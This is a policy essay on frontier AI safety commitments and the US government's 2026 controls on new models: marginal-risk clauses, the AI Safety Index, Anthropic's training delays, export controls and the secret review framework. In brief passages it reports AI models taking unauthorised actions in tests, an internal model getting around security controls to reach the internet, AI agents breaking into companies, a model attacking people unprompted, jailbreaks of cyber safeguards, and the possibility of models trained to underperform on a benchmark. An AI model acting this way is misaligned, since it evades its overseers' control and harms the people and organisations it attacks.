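A marginal-risk clause lets a company judge its model by the risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. Anthropic has one too. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, it may still go ahead, partly on the grounds that its models add little risk. It must then publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the safety officer.

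The reasoning is sound for some dangers but not for accidents. If a competitor's model will explain how to make a pathogen, a terrorist can use it when Anthropic's model refuses, so Anthropic's filter prevents little harm. But suppose two companies each have a model with an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1.99 per cent. The second model nearly doubles the danger, and the first model's existence does not justify that increase.

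Marginal-risk clauses can also raise the accepted level of risk step by step. Suppose two companies start with the same level of risk, and each in turn revises its framework to allow 5 per cent more than the other currently does. The first moves to 105 per cent of the original level, the second to 110.25 per cent, and so on. After ten revisions, five by each company, the level is:

**1.05<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.63**

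The accepted risk has risen by about 63 per cent. Neither company ever exceeded its competitor's level by more than 5 per cent, so each could truthfully call its latest increase small.

The example assumes that each company loosens its rules as far as it can, never tightens them, and measures itself against the other's latest level. Nobody has shown that real companies behave this way, and companies cannot measure catastrophic risk to within 5 per cent. With steps of 2 per cent, ten revisions would add only 22 per cent. If both companies measured themselves against the original level instead, the increase would stop at 5 per cent.

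OpenAI's conditions would prevent this spiral if the company kept to them, because they require it to stay more protective than the competitor it is responding to. But its safeguards could still fall towards those of the most careless developer. Anthropic's clause has no numerical limit and relies on disclosure and the board's approval.

Companies reply that a fixed standard penalises the companies that keep it. A developer that pauses while others continue may lose customers, researchers and influence over how the industry develops. If its customers move to a less careful competitor, the pause could increase the total risk. The same argument appears in debates about AI regulation and competition with China, but it is stronger between companies because a customer can switch from one American model to another in an afternoon.

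The size of the penalty is unclear. According to Atlas Daily, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused Pentagon demands, so taking a stand can attract customers. But a few days of downloads do not show whether businesses would stay with a developer that released nothing new for six months.

A shared standard would remove both the penalty and the spiral, because no company could gain by falling below it. Anthropic's own policy favours this, describing the best arrangement as one in which third parties decide which frontier developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough.

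### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the most prominent outside assessment of these changes. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers relied mostly on public policies, research and disclosures, and partly on a survey that five of the companies completed.

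Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The industry scored lowest on existential safety, which concerns keeping very capable systems under human control.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The three companies with the highest grades are all among these four, so a company can rank well in the index even after it has weakened or dropped a commitment.

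The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, so it is not a neutral observer, and the panel included researchers who share its concerns, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Mistral, which did not answer the survey, objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This objection is reasonable when a bank adapts a model for its own staff, but weak when someone downloads a model to remove its safeguards.

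A C+ is a judgement, and reviewers with other views might well have given different grades. The finding about pause commitments depends much less on who the reviewers were. In Anthropic's case, anyone can check it against the company's own account of why it changed its policy.

### Anthropic postpones a training run

Anthropic later slowed down several times without a binding promise to do so. After some of its models took unauthorised actions during tests in the summer of 2026, it paused part of its training and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained internet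 access.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called such changes a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. The old pause commitments were meant to provide that predictability, but they gave outsiders no way to verify that a company had kept them.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks, to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model. The company had moved pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, from November to January. In the essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". No incident had prompted the decision. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models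 to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, the delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The real loss may be smaller, because staff can improve existing models in the meantime. Anthropic could also afford to wait, because it had raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market eleven days earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

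Amodei's description of the race also suggests that the written policy now requires little. Anthropic promises to delay when it is in the lead, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. If American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, it will seldom have that evidence. When Anthropic slowed down in November, its leaders were free to choose otherwise.

Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the company used such a public statement as cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Outsiders would need to see how Anthropic uses its computers to settle the question. Embedded evaluators, independent experts with access similar to an employee's,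 might be able to settle it, and the company has begun working with them. The White House accord of September 2026 encouraged other developers to take similar steps.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. If it trained such a model every three months, its capability researchers would be without the newest one about 15 per cent of the time. Ordinary pre-release testing does not cover this internal use. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and it can end the experiment at any time.

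Amodei wants Congress to make limits of this kind compulsory. The essay proposes a federal law with risk assessments, mandatory testing by government agencies or testers they license, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human guidance. The law would also block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. States could still set stricter rules in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm their carelessness causes.

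The proposal to block such models closely resembles the promise Anthropic made in 2023 and withdrew in February 2026, except that it would bind every developer. That difference fits Anthropic's stated reason for withdrawing the promise, which was that one company cannot hold back alone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay on the same day calling for shared safety standards and for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Until Congress acts, both companies can change these positions by publishing a new version.

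## The return of US government checks on new models in 2026

The US government began restricting new models in June 2026, months before Amodei asked Congress for compulsory limits. The trigger was Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company at first gave it only to a few partners. Such a model could help a bank find weaknesses in its own software, or help a thief find them first. President Trump had revoked Biden's reporting requirement and was trying to override state AI laws, so his officials had few established ways to deal with a model that worried them.

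### Executive Order 14409

In May the White House drafted an order on government access to new models. Trump cancelled the signing at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected, and said "I didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). He did not say which aspects. The draft had provided for 90 days of access before a wider release. The order he signed on 2 June provides for up to 30, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported.

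The order sets up a way to check new models, though it also praises the refusal to burden industry. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits Trump with eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". Under the order, officials develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model, and the two together select the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

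Much of the order concerns defence against cyberattacks. It creates a clearinghouse to coordinate how software flaws are found and fixes distributed, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Early access to a powerful model gives these defenders a head start. But the benchmark in the Federal Register text measures only cyber abilities, so a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen might not be covered.

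The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If public release followed three weeks later, the public would get the model 51 days after the government. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warned in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the review could delay access to new abilities for companies that depend on frontier models.

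The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the order could not have done so without an existing law or a new one from Congress, and predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt. Ten days after signing the order, the administration restricted two models under a different law.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a possible jailbreak of the safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the United States had applied export controls to the chips used to train AI models, but never to a model.

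The White House and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the controls were imposed. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that they were "a last resort after begging them for hours". CEPA, a think tank, reports that Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum, no technical details and no genuine request to cooperate. The warning about the jailbreak had come from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Officials considered Amazon's findings proof of a national security problem, and Amodei's arguments did not persuade them. Amazon's commercial interest was a good reason for the government to have the findings checked independently, though it does not make them wrong.

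Excluding foreigners would have left much of the risk in place, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Taken literally, the directive also excluded foreign security researchers who could have helped find and fix the flaw. The directive removed the whole risk only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written.

On 26 June the government announced that it would partly lift the controls on Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed blocked, and the government did not explain why. Both models were available again by 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew them.

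The legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules clearly cover someone who sends controlled software abroad. But a person who types a question into a chatbot receives an answer, not the model, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review found nothing in the statute or the regulations establishing that such access is an export. It also noted that the rules exempt software that is already widely available, an exemption that might have covered Fable 5. The controls ended before a court had much chance to settle either point.

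#### Whether the government was punishing Anthropic

Anthropic had already quarrelled with the administration. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation it had never given an American company, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer suspected that the export controls continued this feud and that officials did not find the model very frightening.

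Noble and McSherry (2026) make the fullest version of this objection in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group. They argue that other models had similar abilities to find and exploit software flaws but faced no export controls. They also cite an open letter in which security experts complained that the controls kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems. If attackers will soon have something nearly as good, withdrawing the model could leave everyone less safe.

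The EFF also objects on free speech grounds. In the 1990s it challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that American law protects computer code as speech. It thinks restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns, especially when one official can impose them without a published standard. But it accepts that the cyber risks may eventually justify limited regulation, provided the rules treat companies evenly and burden them no more than necessary.

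The EFF's strongest complaint is about unequal treatment, since the government neither published a standard nor explained why only Anthropic's models failed it. The charge of retaliation is harder to prove. Dislike of Anthropic may explain why the government acted so harshly, but the administration also restricted OpenAI two weeks later, even though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump.

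### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released the model first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and promised to work with the government to make the model generally available as fast as possible. The company did not want government control over access to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

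It is unclear how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who the partners were, while RANE says the government vetted them. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner's article for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. On this view, the export controls made every later request an implied threat. OpenAI has not said so, and it might have agreed anyway, since it had been discussing its plans with officials. Still, a company has a strong reason to treat a request as an order when the government has just shut down a competitor's product.

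Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. Anthropic had also argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, so its dispute with the administration was largely about how officials should use such a power.

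### The industry asks for formal rules

Many technology investors and executives had supported Trump because they expected him not to regulate AI, but by late June some of them wanted regulation. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Politico report in which executives at frontier AI companies said the administration's improvised controls did more damage than anything Biden had proposed.

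Another summary of the same report, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), attributes that comparison to Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration. Khan had an obvious reason to prefer Biden's policies, so the comparison would be much more striking if it came from executives who had opposed them. Both summaries report that the industry wanted clearer rules. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents some leading AI companies, said it wanted to avoid "an ad hoc process and a one-off license process". Companies were also reluctant to press the White House for answers because they feared becoming the next target.

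Khan blamed a lack of preparation. He said officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed, which resulted in an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models. He also said the controls had caused "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". That was an exaggeration if he meant the whole industry. The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 ended within two weeks of his remark, but companies could not have known in June that they would end so soon.

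The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally sympathetic to the technology industry, gives a similar diagnosis in *What Should Be Done* (2026). It calls the system involuntary licensing in practice and complains that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", apparently not even the administration. A developer could spend millions of dollars on stronger safeguards and still not know whether officials would accept them. Publishing a standard would fix this, though officials would first have to decide what makes a model as capable as Mythos safe enough to release.

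Some free-market critics drew a different conclusion. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wrote that arbitrary export controls would "make companies slow-walk new models", according to R Street's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* also argued against a formal vetting system, because a licence could become a "competitive moat" that keeps new companies out. It argued that developers should arrive at standards through experience, although this would be slower and messier.

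### What is still secret about the federal framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the White House says it finished on 1 August. Three days later it presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, who agreed to it. The White House decided not to publish the text. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs some of the contents from press reports and people familiar with the discussions.

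The framework reportedly covers models that are closed (the developer does not publish the weights), state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined the last two terms. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies review it. This timing makes the review more likely to find what customers will encounter, but harder to complete before the planned release date.

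During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's employees face limits on using it. These limits could reduce the danger from internal use, which ordinary release rules miss. Several of the summer's incidents happened while companies were testing models internally. The limits could also slow the company's research, because researchers who wanted to use the new model for their own work would have to wait. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the limits are without seeing the text.

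Open-weight models appear to be exempt. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the text explicitly does not restrict open models once their developers have released them. This spares companies that publish their weights from a review, but it also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington. The framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", and one source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that". Despite the exemption, some American developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

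*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the government has not disclosed what the framework contains, which companies are taking part or what legal authority it rests on. Allen's organisation, Protect Democracy, sued four federal offices on 1 September to obtain this information. In October, Conner (2026) also asked in *The Many Open Questions*, a further analysis for Lawfare, whether companies may share their models with foreign governments. The answer matters to the UK AI Security Institute, among others. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

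Officials have good reasons to keep part of the framework secret. A published list of the hacking tasks in the NSA's benchmark could help attackers, and a developer could train a model to do badly on those tasks. But officials could publish the review procedure, the grounds for a decision and a way to appeal without revealing any of the tasks.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public has no list of partners to check. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models so that its work "can be seen and questioned".

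Google's rapid releases in the autumn show that the framework has not limited the company to one model a month. Officials may be reviewing several models at once, finishing reviews early, or not reviewing every release. Outsiders do not know which, so they cannot yet judge how much delay the framework causes.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the two-page text, companies that train and deploy frontier models are asked to set up four layers of control. The last column of the table applies each layer to an incident like the July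 break-in at Hugging Face.

| Layer | What the accord asks for | How it might help in such an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Staff notice agents leaving the test and stop them |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls and monitoring work, and that staff fix the problems they find | The team discovers beforehand that an alarm is switched off |
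| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | An outsider finds a weakness that staff have missed or played down |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | Directors insist on repairs before testing resumes |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to the accord, it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies committed to them regardless.

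On paper, the third layer is more demanding than the Illinois audit, because the auditor should check whether a company's controls work, not only whether the company has followed its own framework. But the accord creates no legal duty, while Illinois can fine a company that skips its audit. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

All the leading American developers signed the accord, which partly addresses their complaint that a company loses ground to its competitors if it is careful alone. But a company can still save money by quietly weakening its controls, which puts the others at a disadvantage, and they may never find out. The regular meetings could help if companies compare audit results, but they would help more if outsiders could also see the results.

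Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not say who would sit on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He compared the accord to a constitution. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

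### Senator Warner's bill

A bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would have gone further. It would have required developers to give the government 45 days of access to their models, compared with 30 days in Trump's framework, and companies could not have declined. It would also have required them to report incidents, so officials would not have had to rely on companies to volunteer information about events like the July break-in. The bill failed to pass the Senate on the day of the accord.

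Senator Ted Cruz has long objected to rules of this kind because he thinks they would make America lose its lead over China. By September 2026, however, he was negotiating the separate Senate bill that would let the government block some unsafe models. That power would restrict developers more than a 45-day review would, so Cruz was not rejecting every safety requirement.

### What the improvised controls say about the barrier argument

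The June restrictions were shorter than the 30 days allowed for review under the voluntary framework the industry later accepted. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI's general release slipped by about two weeks. Yet companies complained about the improvised controls and asked for a formal process, which suggests that they minded the unpredictability more than the lost time. This fits the research on regulatory uncertainty. Developers can schedule a launch around a 30-day review, but customers who have built products on Fable 5 cannot prepare for suddenly losing access to it on a Friday evening.

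Nobody has published a measurement of what the episode cost, and a predictable rule could do more damage than occasional unexpected shutdowns. Suppose a company releases four major models a year. A rule that delays each by two weeks causes 56 days of delay. Without the rule, if each release has a one in four chance of a three-week shutdown, the expected loss is 21 days. The rule then does less damage only if a day of unexpected shutdown is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as a day of planned delay. That is plausible for a product that thousands of businesses already use, but less so for one that nobody has received yet.

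Even without a safety rule, developers may not be free to release their models, as events in June 2026 showed. Trump's administration was as hostile to AI regulation as any government could be expected to be, and it had just signed an order disclaiming compulsory approval. It still shut down a company's best models within hours when they alarmed it. The barrier argument usually leaves out this possibility because it compares a safety rule with complete freedom to release models. Developers who defeat a testing law may instead face an official's sudden decision under a law not written for AI.

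Thierer and other free-market critics could reply that officials should lose this power. Companies would then face less uncertainty, but Congress would have to limit export controls and other national security powers, which it would be unlikely to do just after AI agents had broken into several companies. A president's promise not to intervene would not be enough, since the June order contained something close to one.

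The June restrictions are weak evidence that government checks make people safer. Officials worried that users might jailbreak Mythos 5. In July, after the government had let the model return, the UK AI Security Institute found that it could attack real people and organisations without any user asking it to. Nineteen days of export controls had not revealed that problem, and a ban on foreign users would have kept out the British testers who found it.
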